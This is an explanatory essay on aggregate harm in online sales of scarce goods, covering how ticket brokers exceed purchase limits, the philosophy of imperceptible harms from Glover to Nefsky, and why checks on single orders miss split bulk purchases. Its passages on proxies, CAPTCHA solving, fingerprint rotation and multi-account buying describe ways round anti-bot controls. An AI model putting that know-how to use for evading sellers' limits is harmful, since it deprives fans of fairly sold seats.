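# Aggregate Harm from Individually Permissible Actions Executed at Scale

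## How scarce goods are sold online and what buying bots do

Aggregate harm is harm that a set of actions causes together, even though no single action does enough harm for anyone to forbid it. Online sales of scarce goods regularly produce it. For example, a concert has a fixed number of seats, the seller limits each buyer to a few, and nobody objects when a fan buys four. But if one firm makes that same purchase hundreds of times, other fans find the concert sold out, and many of them then pay the firm a markup for the seats they had tried to buy.

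In January 2016 New York's Attorney General, Eric Schneiderman, published *Obstructed View*, the report of a three-year investigation into the ticket trade. It found that on 8 December 2014 a single broker, a business that buys tickets to resell, bought 1,012 tickets to one U2 concert at Madison Square Garden in the first minute of the sale. The seller claimed to have a four-ticket limit, according to Global News' *Inquiry finds sales of concert tickets are a fixed game*. The broker used a bot, software that carries out online actions without a person performing each one. Fortune's *What New York's Attorney General Thinks About Ticket Bots* (2016) reports that two such bots bought 15,087 tickets to twenty U2 concerts that day.

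At four tickets an order, 1,012 tickets take 253 orders, and a fan could have placed any one of them.

### One concert sale, step by step

The artist and the artist's managers settle the ticket price with a booking agent and a promoter, the company that arranges and markets the concert. The venue usually has an exclusive contract with one ticket seller. In the United States that seller is most often Ticketmaster, a subsidiary of the concert company Live Nation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, and seven states sued both companies in 2025. Their *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalties, And Other Relief* (2025) puts Ticketmaster's share of ticketing at major concert venues at roughly 80% or more. Live Nation disputes the charges. A federal judge refused to dismiss the claims in September 2026 (Atkins, 2026, *Live Nation Can't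 Ditch FTC's Ticket Scalping Case*). The complaint's account of the business is still an allegation, though much of it quotes the companies' own documents.

Organisers often price tickets to bring in as much revenue as they can, but they deliberately price some events lower (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Popular artists do this partly to keep tickets affordable and fans loyal. For one sold-out rock concert, *Event Ticket Sales* (GAO, 2018) reports first-sale prices of about $50 to $100 and resale listings from about $90 to $790. The resale figures are asking prices, and some of those tickets may have sold for less or not at all. Still, anyone who buys a ticket to a show like that at face value can expect it to be worth more than they paid, which is why people buy in bulk.

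Many seats never reach the public sale. In the New York investigation's sample of high-grossing concerts, an average of 38% of tickets went to presales for groups such as fan club members or holders of a particular credit card, and organisers held back another 16% for industry insiders, leaving 46% for the public. People in the industry gave GAO lower figures for presales, typically 10% to 30% at major concerts, so the New York average may apply only to the biggest shows. *Prepared Statement for the Record* (Schneiderman, 2016) describes a more extreme case, two Justin Bieber concerts at an 18,000-seat arena for which the general public could buy only 2,000 seats. Organisers therefore create part of the scarcity themselves, whether or not bots are used. Brokers also get into the presales by joining fan clubs and holding several of the sponsoring bank's cards.

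The artist usually also sets the purchase limit, the most tickets one buyer is allowed, which is typically four to ten. To buy tickets, a fan needs an account with the seller that includes a name, an email address and a means of payment. Ticketmaster's rules have required each account to belong to one person and forbidden using several accounts to exceed the limit.

Before a big sale opens, the fan logs in early and enters an online waiting room, a page that holds people back so that the crowd does not overwhelm the site. When the sale opens, software gives everyone in the room a place in a queue, in many systems at random, and admits them in batches. Logging in early may therefore not improve a fan's place, but entering many times under different names greatly improves the chance of getting an early one.

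The FTC's lawyers took screenshots of the next steps for a Bad Bunny concert in Chicago in March 2024. The fan picks a row from a seating map, listed at $245 a seat, and chooses up to six seats. Other buyers can still take those seats until the fan clicks "Next," which reserves them and opens a payment page with a countdown clock. Sellers commonly allow about ten minutes, during which the seats disappear from other buyers' maps. The fan then enters a card number and places the order. Two tickets come to $662.21, including about $111 in fees and $61 in tax.

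Fans who reach the front of the queue too late to buy a ticket often find tickets to the same concert almost immediately on resale sites, where sellers usually set their own prices. StubHub is the best known of these sites, and Ticketmaster lists resale tickets beside its own unsold ones. When someone buys a resale ticket on Ticketmaster that the company first sold, it voids the original and issues a new one, so the second buyer never learns who bought the seat first.

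### Who earns what from a resale

Suppose a broker buys a ticket with a face value of $100 and resells it for $200 through the company that first sold it. GAO found that fees on the first sale averaged 27% of face value in a sample of 31 events, which is too small to represent the whole market. According to the FTC, Ticketmaster charges brokers 5% to 8% of the resale price to list a ticket, and the second buyer pays another 17% to 23% on top of that price. The money then divides roughly like this:

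| Part of the final price | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | $100 | The concert's organisers, including the artist |
| Fees on the first sale | $27 | Ticket seller and venue |
| Broker's listing fee | $10–16 | Resale site |
| Second buyer's fee | $34–46 | Resale site |
| Broker's margin | $57–63 | Broker |
| Fan's total cost | $234–246 | |

The artist earns nothing from the markup unless the artist's side sold tickets directly to the broker. Every artists' representative GAO interviewed denied doing that, but one resale company told GAO that representatives of popular artists had twice offered it blocks of seats. The ticket seller collects fees three times on one seat if the ticket is resold on its own site, but only once if the original buyer attends the concert. According to the FTC's complaint, Ticketmaster collected $3.7 billion in fees on resale tickets from 2019 to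 2024. Ordinary people who resell a ticket they cannot use pay the site 13% to 15%, which is more than brokers pay.

Those ordinary people are a minority in this market. Live Nation (2025) told US senators in a letter that brokers accounted for 80% to 100% of the inventory on StubHub, SeatGeek and Vivid Seats. The company has an interest in describing its rivals that way, but the resale sites that spoke to GAO also said that brokers made most of the sales on their sites. According to the FTC, brokers' tickets accounted for 78% of consumer spending on resale concert tickets on Ticketmaster's own site in early 2023.

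A broker's margin is less certain than it looks in the table. Brokers pay for staff and software, and they sometimes misjudge demand. One study of 56 concerts in 2004, which GAO summarises, found that 26% of resold tickets went for less than face value. The average markup in the New York data was 49%, but the averages for individual brokers ran from 15% to 112%. Brokers can make up for thin margins by selling more tickets. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues ticket broker for allegedly violating purchase limits* describes a lawsuit in which the FTC alleges that the broker REPS & Company bought more than 18.5 million tickets from 2022 on, for over $1.3 billion, and made at least $120.8 million from reselling them, or about $6.50 a ticket. On one Beyoncé concert in Kansas City, the alleged profit was $833,000 on 7,624 tickets, or about $109 each. A broker with margins like these wants as many tickets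 as it can get to the few most popular shows, and a purchase limit of eight makes that harder.

### Limited sneaker releases

Sneaker brands sell some models in much the same way. The brand makes a limited number of pairs, sets a retail price below what collectors would pay, and announces a release date and time. Customers log in to an app or a shop's website and can usually buy one pair each. Resale sites such as StockX soon list the shoes, often before the first buyers have received them. Some releases use a draw instead of selling to whoever checks out first. Customers enter during a short window, and software picks the winners. Speed doesn't help in a draw, but entering from 300 accounts still improves a person's chances.

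Tickets and shoes differ in ways that matter to a bulk buyer, meaning a person or firm that uses software or hired people to acquire far more than the purchase limit. A ticket is worthless after the concert, so a broker who has bought too many must cut prices as the date approaches, while a shoe reseller can wait for a better price. Shoes also have to be shipped to a postal address, which gives the seller another detail to compare across orders. Tickets are delivered to a phone, but the seller can cancel them at any time until the holder enters the venue. A shoe brand has no such control once a pair leaves the warehouse. The federal statute against evading purchase limits covers only event tickets.

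### What a bot does faster than a person

A person buying a ticket has to read the seating map, choose a seat and enter their card details. A bot sends the seller's website the same information with every field filled in beforehand. Schneiderman told the Senate that bots complete each transaction far faster than human buyers and can carry out thousands at the same time. One bot user in his investigation bought 520 tickets to a Beyoncé concert in Brooklyn in three minutes. Three of the biggest users together bought more than 140,000 tickets to New York events over three years.

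Bots also keep checking after the initial rush and buy seats that organisers release later. They can do harm even without buying anything, because a seat in a bot's basket looks sold to everyone else until the hold expires. In the opening minutes of a sale, a concert can therefore appear to have far fewer seats available than it does. Event organisers told GAO that this drives fans to resale sites while seats are still available at face value.

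To get past a purchase limit, a bulk buyer has to look like many customers, no matter how fast they buy. Sellers have only a few ways to tell customers apart online.

One way sellers detect bulk buying is by IP address, the string of numbers that identifies a computer or local network on the internet. If a dozen orders for the same concert come from one address, the seller can block them. A proxy service gets around this by relaying a buyer's traffic through other machines, so that the seller's website records those machines' addresses instead. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) against the Georgia broker Elite Events and Tickets alleges that the firm gave one worker in the Philippines 20 proxy addresses, all on American networks.

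A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as reading distorted letters or picking out every photo with a car. Some bots solve these tests with character recognition. Others forward the image to a paid worker, who types the answer.

A site can also recognise a returning device by its browser fingerprint, the combination of dozens of settings that the site can read when a browser loads a page, such as software version, screen size, time zone, language and installed fonts. Each setting is common, but the combination is often rare enough to identify the device even after the user has deleted the site's cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser to remember a visitor. To avoid being recognised, bulk buyers use tools that present a different fingerprint for each account. The Elite Events complaint describes a simpler tool, the multi-session browser,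 which runs many separate sessions on one computer and can give each its own proxy.

Nobody knows how much of the traffic in a sale comes from bots. A Live Nation executive told senators in January 2026 that the company had blocked 566 million bots a day in the last quarter of 2025, according to Medill on the Hill's *Senators unite on need to solve unfair ticketing practices by automated bots* (2026). That number probably counts attempts rather than separate programs, and it excludes bots that got through. One ticketing company told GAO that bots made about 21% of the ticket inquiries for two high-demand shows. Another said it could not be certain whether a bot had made a given purchase.

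Bulk buyers also don't need a bot for every purchase. According to the FTC, Elite Events recruited hundreds of people, whom it called pullers, and paid them commission to buy tickets through accounts the firm controlled. It allegedly used at least 55 Ticketmaster accounts to collect 409 tickets to a Tate McRae concert in Cleveland, at $50 to $75 each, and resold them for about $120 to $200. The singer's concerts had purchase limits of four to eight tickets. In the general sale, the firm's buyers took 263 of the 409 tickets in 91 transactions, or about three per transaction.

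The average order was for three tickets, which is fewer than the limit allowed and a normal number for a family. Each order came from a named account and was paid for with a working card. The same could be true of each of the 253 or more orders behind the U2 tickets in New York. If every purchase looked like a fan's, it is unclear what should have stopped them.

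## When many permitted acts add up to a harm

A seller has no reason to refuse a single order for three tickets, and a broker can point this out when somebody objects to the other ninety. This defense deserves a proper answer because the broker is often right about the single order. Answering it requires a stricter definition of aggregate harm than the concert example provides.

The harm of a set of acts is how much worse off people are if all of them happen than if none do. It is an aggregate harm if it is bad enough that people would forbid it, but no act in the set would do enough harm to be forbidden if it were the only one. Each act is judged alone because measuring the harm it adds to all the others can blame every act for the whole harm. For example, if a server crashes at exactly the 10,000th request, each of the 10,000 requests would count as having done all the damage, because the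 server would not have crashed without it.

The definition does not depend on whether an order breaks any rules. An order can do almost no harm even if it breaks the seller's terms, or do real harm while complying with them. Both defenders and critics of bulk buying tend to treat "harmless" and "allowed" as if they meant the same thing.

### Three ways small acts add up

Some harms grow in proportion to the number of acts. If deleting an unwanted email takes five seconds, one such email is too small a burden to complain about, but a million take up about 1,389 hours of their recipients' time.

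Scarce units are different because the harm from buying them depends on how many other people want them. Suppose 1,500 fans each want one of 1,000 seats at face value. Even without a broker, 500 will miss out. If a broker takes 400 seats, 900 will miss out at that price, so each seat the broker buys excludes one more fan. Now suppose only 700 fans want a seat. The hall has 300 seats to spare, so the broker's 400 purchases exclude only 100 fans. The same orders do four times as much harm at the popular show, but someone who saw only the orders couldn't tell which show that was.

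When a harm has a threshold, added actions do no damage until their total exceeds what the system can handle. Suppose a ticket website can serve 10,000 page requests a second and fans send 8,000. If a broker's software adds 1,500, nobody notices, but if it adds 2,500, the site goes down for everyone, including the broker. Real servers usually slow down before they fail, so the cutoff is seldom this sharp.

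A big ticket sale can involve all of these, since pages slow down, seats run out and the site sometimes crashes. For bulk buying, the scarcity of seats matters most, and it makes the moral calculation easier than in the examples philosophers usually use.

### Split plans and uncoordinated crowds

Aggregate harm differs from a wrongful plan that someone has split into innocent-looking steps. Suppose a burglar buys a crowbar, finds out when a family will be on holiday and rents a van. The danger comes from how these steps fit together. Without the van the burglary may fail, while buying a hundred crowbars would make it no worse. A bulk buyer's orders are all alike, and the harm grows with their number.

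Brokers do plan their purchases. The FTC alleges that on 20 November 2024 the chief operating officer of Elite Events emailed more than fifty employees and agents about the Tate McRae concert in Cleveland. He told them to "buy all we can", and to use a new account, card number and email address if they had already bought tickets to it. Somebody chose the total and split it into orders small enough to pass. But if one recipient had ignored the email, the others' purchases would still have gone through, and a few more fans would have got seats.

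Harm can also build up without anyone planning it. If 400 fans each buy one spare ticket to resell, as many people miss out as when one broker buys 400, but no one chose the total and no fan could have prevented more than one lost seat. Discussing harms of this kind, such as those from flights, air-conditioning and car journeys, Lichtenberg (2010) argued in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties* that the classic picture of harm, in which one person's discrete act has observable consequences for particular people, no longer explains how our behaviour affects others. The remedies also differ, because a ticket seller can cancel one broker's 400 orders but has to change the rules for everyone to stop 400 fans.

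Most sold-out concerts fall somewhere between the case where one broker causes the shortage and the case where a crowd of small buyers does. Elite Events' 409 tickets for Cleveland were about 2% of the seats in an arena that holds roughly 19,000, and the FTC attributes the shortages on that tour to the firm "and other ticket scalpers". Each broker could therefore say, as a small buyer might, that the show would have sold out anyway. That excuse fails when seats are scarce, because if the show would have sold out anyway, other people wanted all 409 of those seats.

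### "Each order was allowed, so all of them were"

Set out in steps, the broker's defence runs like this:

1. Each order, judged by itself, was permissible.
2. Whether an order is permissible does not depend on what else the same buyer has ordered.
3. If every act in a set is permissible, then doing all of them is permissible.
4. So all the orders together were permissible.

The second step is false whenever a permission has a limit on quantity. If a library lends ten books at a time, a reader may borrow any book on its shelves but not all of them, because an eleventh isn't allowed until one of the first ten is returned.

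Logicians make the same point about the third step. In the standard treatment, an act is permissible if the agent does it in at least one acceptable course of events. "You may do A" and "you may do B" therefore don't imply "you may do A and B", because there may be an acceptable course that includes A and another that includes B, but none that includes both. For example, a person who is free to marry either of two people is not free to marry both.

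A purchase limit is a permission of this sort. With a limit of four tickets, a buyer may place any one of 253 four-ticket orders, but may not then place the others. Because the orders can be identical, the violation is hard to detect for anyone inspecting them one at a time. That doesn't excuse the buyer, who knows how many orders there were.

The broker can fall back on the argument that the seller's limit is an arbitrary rule and that only harm matters. On this argument, if no single order hurt anybody, the orders together hurt nobody. Philosophers have studied that inference for fifty years.

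### Acts that seem to make no difference

In 1975 the British philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a village where a hundred people each have a hundred beans for lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits have moral doubts about doing this again, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken enough from any one villager to make a noticeable difference to that person.

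Glover thought it absurd to call the second raid innocent. He proposed dividing the harm among the acts, so that if it takes a hundred acts to make a noticeable difference, each does a hundredth of the harm. He meant this for harms that come in degrees, such as hunger, and not for cases with a real cutoff, such as winning an election.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, made the example harder to dismiss. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns one victim's switch a thousand times. The victim can't feel any single turn, but together the turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit called them the harmless torturers, and concluded that an act that harms nobody perceptibly can still be wrong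 because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agreed with him on the main point and applied it to the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which allegedly did many people slight harm they could not feel, in addition to causing deaths and illnesses.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tried to do without sets. He argued that many cases in which an act seems to make no difference have a hidden trigger. Suppose a shop orders another 25 chickens each time it has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 sets off an order for 25 birds. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 deaths, which is an expected harm of one death. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) gives the general rule that a 1/N chance of doing N units of harm is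 an expected harm of one unit, whatever N is. This calculation holds only if the customer has no idea where the count stands. A customer with good reason to think it is nowhere near 25 does much less expected harm.

Kagan then argued that the torturers' case has triggers too. If we ask a victim after every turn how bad the pain is, the answer will be "mild" at the start and "severe" at the end. The answer must therefore change at some turn, and that turn made a difference the victim could report.

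Nefsky replied in the same journal that year, in a paper on consequentialism and collective harm, objecting that Kagan's reasoning is the old puzzle of the heap. If we remove sand one grain at a time and ask a person at each step whether a heap is left, the answer will at some point switch to "no". It hardly follows that removing that grain made the difference between a heap and something else. Similarly, a victim's report may change at turn 412 without turn 412 having made the pain worse in any way that matters. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* goes further, arguing that where there is no sharp cutoff, there may be no fact of the matter about whether one contribution played any causal role at all.

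Nefsky's argument seems stronger, at least about pain, but one can condemn the torturers without settling the dispute. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, argues that an act can be wrong because it can cause an effect together with other acts, even if its own effect is imperceptible with those other acts held fixed. People act wrongly by ignoring the risk of contributing to such an effect.

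This reasoning isn't needed for seats at a sold-out concert, because they come in whole units and someone misses out on each one a bulk buyer takes. The buyer looks more like the torturers in McMahan (2021), *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, who inflict a small but perceptible harm on each of a large number of victims. McMahan asks what people may do to defend against them, and a ticket seller faces roughly the same question.

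Ticket sales raise a different problem, because a fan who buys the last four seats excludes four people just as a broker would. Every act also belongs to many sets. The fan's order is one of the thousand purchases that together left 500 people without a seat, so a rule against belonging to a harmful set would prohibit the fan's order too. Parfit saw the general problem and limited his principle to the smallest group whose members, by all acting differently, would have prevented the harm. That still doesn't single out the broker in a sold-out hall, since if any four buyers had not bought, the four people who missed out could have had seats. Singling out the broker requires some reason to group the broker's orders together, separately from the fans' orders.

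### When one agent performs every act

The obvious reason is that one agent chose all the acts. In Parfit's older arrangement, each torturer turned one victim's switch a thousand times. No single turn made a difference the victim could feel, but nobody thinks the torturer was innocent. The puzzle arises only when the torturers divide each victim's turns among themselves. A bulk buyer is like the single torturer, because the people it hires all act on its behalf.

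A single fan can say that abstaining would hardly change how many people get in, but the executive who emailed fifty buyers could have released hundreds of seats by not sending the email. A broker also can't plead ignorance about where the harm begins. According to the FTC, Elite Events had a guide entitled "Ticket Broker's Playbook: Finding Events That Sell Out Fast". The firm was looking for shows like the hall with 1,500 fans in the numerical example above, where every extra seat bought excludes someone, and avoiding shows like the one with 700.

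The philosopher Warren Quinn showed in 1990 that even a single agent with full control can reach a bad outcome through steps that each seem worthwhile. His self-torturer wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can raise the setting by one and receive $10,000, but he can never lower it. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week the money seems worth taking. At 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to zero. Quinn advised choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it, even though one more step will look attractive then.

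A purchase limit is also a stopping point, but an outsider has to impose it. The self-torturer eventually feels the pain and wishes he had stopped, but a broker never does, because other people go without the seats and each additional seat is as profitable as the last until demand runs out.

A large total from one agent does not prove wrongdoing. A teacher who books sixty seats for a school trip also displaces sixty people, but most of us would see nothing wrong in it if the seller takes group bookings, partly because the pupils will use the seats and the teacher has told the seller what they are for. A large total gives the seller a reason to investigate, but some further fact has to show that the buyer had no claim to so many seats.

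Harassment law has worked this way for decades. England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 forbids a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment, and where there is one victim it requires conduct on at least two occasions. US federal stalking law defines a course of conduct as a pattern of two or more acts with a continuity of purpose. In *Iqbal v Dean Manson Solicitors* (2011), the English Court of Appeal held that the course of conduct must amount to harassment, but the individual incidents need not. Automation is no defence. In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), a former customer kept receiving bills and threatening letters for money she did not owe. The company pointed out that a computer had generated them, but the same court refused to throw out her claim.

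The comparison has an important practical limit. A victim of harassment receives every letter and can keep them together. Each person a broker excludes sees only a page offering no seats, and doesn't know who else saw it or why. Only the seller has all the orders in one place.

### Is each purchase really permissible?

Philosophers can stipulate that pressing a button is innocent, but ticket brokers have a weaker case that each of their purchases is, and how weak depends on how they buy.

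False names are the easy case because even an order for two tickets under an invented name breaks Ticketmaster's terms. The policy that the FTC quotes, in force from January 2021, required accounts to contain "valid and verifiable information", and Ticketmaster could cancel orders if the name, address, phone number or IP address was false. The FTC alleges that Elite Events opened some of its accounts under invented names. The firm settled in July 2026 without admitting or denying the allegations, according to AJC's *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (2026). REPS & Company, a San Diego broker sued by the government in October 2026, allegedly used other people's names, addresses and phone numbers. One person's identity was connected to 40 accounts, according to EURweb's *Beyoncé Fans Targeted in Alleged $120M Ticket Resale Scheme, According to Feds*.

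The defence fails at its first step for orders like these, but the breach is separate from the harm. A fan who gives a false name for privacy and buys two tickets commits the same breach, and leaves other fans no worse off than an honest order would. Sellers want real names largely so that they can count how many tickets each person buys. A false name gives the seller grounds to cancel an order, and it is evidence that the buyer expected the true total to cause trouble. But it doesn't explain what is wrong with buying 400 tickets, because just as many fans would miss the show if the broker found 100 real people to put their names to the orders.

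Brokers have done roughly that, which makes the employee's real account a harder case. Suppose someone who works for a broker has one account, in their own name and at their own address, and buys six tickets to a show with a limit of six. The account is real, the order is within the limit, and people often buy tickets for friends and bosses.

Whether the order is permissible then depends on who the buyer is. According to the FTC, Elite Events required recruits to hand over their account passwords, loaded its own virtual cards into the accounts, and had to approve each purchase before checkout. Recruits who bought the wrong tickets did not get their money back. On those facts, the firm seems to be the buyer, with the recruit only placing the order for it, so the firm had used up its allowance after the first order. The answer is less clear when a broker has a little less control. If a broker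 only announces that it will pay well for McRae tickets, a person who buys six and resells them has acted on their own account, and the broker has bought nothing from Ticketmaster.

The sellers' terms do not fully settle this. Ticketmaster's policy, in effect since August 2025, forbids using multiple accounts, payment methods or home addresses to get around the limit, and also "engaging in any behavior" to that end. That plainly covers the employer who gives the instruction, but less clearly covers an employee who places one order and knows little about the rest. AXS, a rival ticket seller, sets its limits per customer or household, and neither term ordinarily describes a firm with fifty buyers.

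Key Investment Group, a Baltimore broker that the FTC sued in 2025, has based its defence on this uncertainty. In a statement in PYMNTS's *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller Key Investment Group, Alleging Illegal Tactics*, a representative objected that on the agency's reading anyone who buys more than four tickets or uses more than one account could be breaking federal law. The firm also sued the FTC, and a spokesperson said in an accompanying statement, quoted by TicketNews (2025), that the same reading would cover nearly every Fortune 500 company. The firm also argued that Ticketmaster takes no meaningful action against multiple accounts and that there is therefore nothing to circumvent.

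The first complaint has some merit, since a company whose thirty sales staff each take clients to a concert does resemble a broker if one counts only accounts. This shows that the number of accounts is a poor measure of wrongdoing, but it doesn't discredit the number of seats as a measure. Ticketmaster's tolerance is an even weaker moral defence. A broker may not have wronged a seller who knowingly let it exceed the limit, but the limit also protects other fans, who haven't agreed to the exception. How much these arguments help in court depends on what the statute forbids. *FTC's BOTS Suit Survives Because Law Not Just About Bots* (Koenig, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Maryland refused in April 2026 to dismiss the FTC's case.

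In the hardest case, the buyer takes only one item. Someone wants a pair of limited sneakers to wear. They use their own name, address and card, and run a bot because it completes the checkout faster than they can. The order breaks the shop's terms if they forbid automated checkout. But one pair still goes to one customer, as the shop intended. The bot changes which people miss out, though just as many would have missed out if everyone had typed by hand.

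That is a kind of queue-jumping, and how much it matters depends on how many people do it. Suppose 10,000 customers each want one of 1,000 pairs. If nobody uses a bot, each has a 10% chance. If 100 use bots and always succeed, everyone else's chance falls to about 9.1%, a change none of them would notice. If 900 use bots, it falls to 1.1%, which leaves the others little reason to try. No bot user has taken more than a fair share, and they may not know of one another. This is another uncoordinated crowd, with no large buyer to find. A shop can remove the bots' advantage by switching to a draw that ignores speed, which suggests that the way it sold the shoes was as much at fault as the customers were.

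### What the people who missed out lost

The harm that bulk buyers do is hard to quantify, as the figures in the REPS case show. The government filed its complaint on 15 October 2026, and no court has ruled on it. The alleged profit of $120.8 million on 18.5 million tickets averages about $6.50 a ticket. The tickets were for at least 83,500 events at which the government alleges the firm exceeded the limit between January 2022 and October 2025. That is about 220 tickets an event, which cost the firm an average of about $70 each.

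New Santa Ana's *Feds sue So. California ticket broker over alleged $120.8M ticket resale scheme* does the same division and calls the $120.8 million the best estimate of what consumers were overcharged. The resulting figure of $6.50 is wrong, though it seems too small a harm for anyone to bother forbidding. Some of its errors overstate the harm while others understate it.

An average of this kind nets gains against losses. Suppose a broker buys ten tickets at $70 each, then sells four to a popular show for $60 more than it paid and six to a different show for $30 less. It gains $240 and loses $180, for a net profit of $60, or $6 a ticket. The four fans at the popular show were still out of pocket by at least $60 each, and the other six buyers' bargains do not reduce that loss. The alleged profits on individual REPS concerts vary accordingly. The Beyoncé concert in Kansas City brought in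 about $109 a ticket, while a 2024 Pitbull concert near Syracuse earned about $22 a ticket ($120,109 on 5,430 tickets), according to Alston (2026), in *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes*. Elite Events, which mainly targeted shows likely to sell out, allegedly made over $3.5 million on 86,869 tickets, or about $40 each.

Profit also leaves out what other businesses collect. In the earlier example of a $100 ticket that resells for $200, the broker keeps $57 to $63. The fan pays $234 to $246 for a seat that would have cost $127 with fees in the first sale. That is $107 to $119 extra, nearly twice the broker's profit, and the resale site takes most of the rest.

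The largest omission in counting profit is the fans who are priced out, who are exactly the people the purchase limit was supposed to help. Suppose going to that concert is worth $180 to someone. At $127 they would have gone and been $53 better off. At $240 they stay home and lose that $53 benefit, but this adds nothing to anybody's profit, so it isn't counted. A fan who would have paid $400 still buys a ticket, and the profit from that sale is counted.

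Other considerations lower the estimate. Some of the 83,500 events surely did not sell out, and at those a broker's purchases may have excluded no one. At events that did sell out, rival brokers might have bought many of the same seats anyway. The government writes cautiously of consumers who "otherwise may have been able to purchase those tickets" at lower prices, in the complaint quoted in Stereogum's *DOJ Sues Scalper For Illegally Buying 18.5M Tickets* (2026). Some people also gain from resale, such as a fan who decides late and is glad to find a seat at any price, so we need separate evidence to determine whether the practice harms buyers as a whole.

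Measuring the loss properly would require knowing, for each show, how many people tried and failed to buy at face value, how many of them would have succeeded without the broker, and what the seat was worth to them. A broker's books contain none of this. The seller's queue logs might supply part of it, since they record who was waiting when the seats ran out.

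## Why checks on single purchases miss bulk buying

A seller may have all the orders on file, but it usually has to accept or refuse each one while the buyer waits. Many of the defences it uses at that moment are single-action checks, which use only the features of one purchase, request or session. Examples include CAPTCHAs and caps on the number of tickets in an order. These checks stop a lot of crude software, but they do much less against a buyer who has split a large purchase into ordinary-looking orders, and cleverer checks of the same kind would not change that.

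### Orders that look the same

The argument is short:

1. A single-action check decides whether to block an order using only that order's features, such as the number of tickets, the card, the device and the time spent on the page.
2. A bulk buyer's orders have the same features as ordinary buyers' orders, in the same proportions.
3. So the check blocks the same share of the bulk buyer's orders as of everyone else's.

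Let c(x) be the chance that the check blocks an order with features x. Let p(x) be the share of fans' orders with those features, and q(x) the share of the bulk buyer's orders with them. The false alarm rate, or the share of fans' orders that the check wrongly blocks, is the sum of p(x)c(x) over every possible x. The share of the bulk buyer's orders that it blocks is the sum of q(x)c(x). If p and q are the same for every x, the two sums are equal whatever c is, so the result holds for a simple rule, a coin toss and the best machine-learning model anyone could train.

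Suppose a check wrongly blocks 1% of fans' orders. Elite Events allegedly placed 91 orders in the general sale for the Tate McRae concert in Cleveland. If those orders looked like fans' orders, the check would on average have blocked about one and let ninety through. It would have had a 60% chance of blocking at least one, but the seller would have learned nothing from that, since the check blocks fans' orders at the same rate. A block would also have hurt a fan more than the firm, because the fan might miss the concert, while a firm with 55 accounts can try again from another one.

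Real orders are never exactly alike, so a looser version of the argument is more useful. Let d be the largest difference, across all categories of orders, between the share of fans' orders in a category and the share of the bulk buyer's. The share of the bulk buyer's orders that a single-action check catches can then be at most its false alarm rate (the share of fans' orders it refuses) plus d. For example, suppose 30% of the bulk buyer's orders and 20% of fans' orders are for the cheapest section, and the orders are otherwise alike. Then d is 10 percentage points. A seller that refused every order for the cheapest section would stop 30% of the bulk buyer's orders, but also 20% of fans' orders. A seller willing to lose only 1% of fans' orders could refuse one in twenty cheapest-section orders at random, which would stop 1.5% of the bulk buyer's orders.

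An order for the cheapest section is weak evidence that the buyer is a broker, but it becomes much more useful when the seller knows which orders came from the same buyer. Among 91 orders from unrelated fans, about 18 would be for the cheapest section, and there would be 27 or more only about 2% of the time. A broker's 91 orders would include about 27 on average. The seller can make this comparison without learning anything else about the individual orders.

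### What software gives away

How closely a bulk buyer's orders resemble a fan's depends heavily on whether software or a person places them. A single request can reveal that software sent it.

F5 Labs, the research arm of a company that sells bot defences, tracked one reseller's software through a large shoe retailer's release of limited-edition sneakers. F5's system was monitoring the site without blocking anything, so the reseller had no reason to change tactics. The software opened more than 2,600 fake accounts over three weeks. When the release began, it sent 44 million requests to add shoes to a basket within a few hours. None of them contained a referrer, the field where a browser normally records the page a visitor came from. Customers add a shoe to the basket from its own page, but the software had written its requests in advance and never opened that page.

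The retailer could have noticed the empty field in any of the 44 million requests. The assumption that bulk orders look like ordinary ones was therefore false for this reseller, and a check on individual requests would have worked, at least until the reseller found out why its requests were failing.

Other signs of false accounts that F5 describes appear only when someone compares accounts. False accounts often share a password or have usernames numbered in sequence, but each password or username looks ordinary on its own. The volume of traffic was also conspicuous only in total, though even a simple count of requests by address or account would have exposed it. The requests came from over 25,000 IP addresses, with up to 1,760 requests per address, and there were about 17,000 requests for every false account. Over the three weeks, bots of all kinds sent 99.8% of the traffic to the retailer's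 site and app.

That percentage describes requests and is weak evidence of who got the shoes. F5 quotes a Nike executive who put bots at up to 50% of the entries for a sought-after release. F5's estimate that this one reseller earned $1.1 million to $2 million is also uncertain, because F5 assumed a total of 10,000 pairs instead of counting them. That is nearly four pairs for each of the 2,600 false accounts. If the retailer enforced the usual limit of one pair per customer, those accounts could have bought only 2,600 pairs, for a profit of roughly $290,000 to $520,000 at F5's own margins. F5 calls its assumption conservative because the software tried to check out 278,000 times, but it also thinks there were so many attempts because banks were refusing stolen cards.

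Hired people leave fewer traces of this sort. In 2021, the FTC brought its first cases under the federal statute against evading purchase limits, accusing three New York brokers of using automated software to buy tens of thousands of tickets. Its later complaints describe a lot of buying by hand. In its suit against the agency, Key Investment Group (2025) described itself as one of the resellers "who do not use bots", and Pollstar reports that the firm told the court it used digital tools with human users. The firm has an obvious interest in saying so, but EURweb's summary of the allegations also describes workers in the Philippines, hired by REPS & Company, who operated an average of 19 accounts each. At that rate, about 70 people could have run the 1,300 accounts used to buy the 7,624 Beyoncé tickets.

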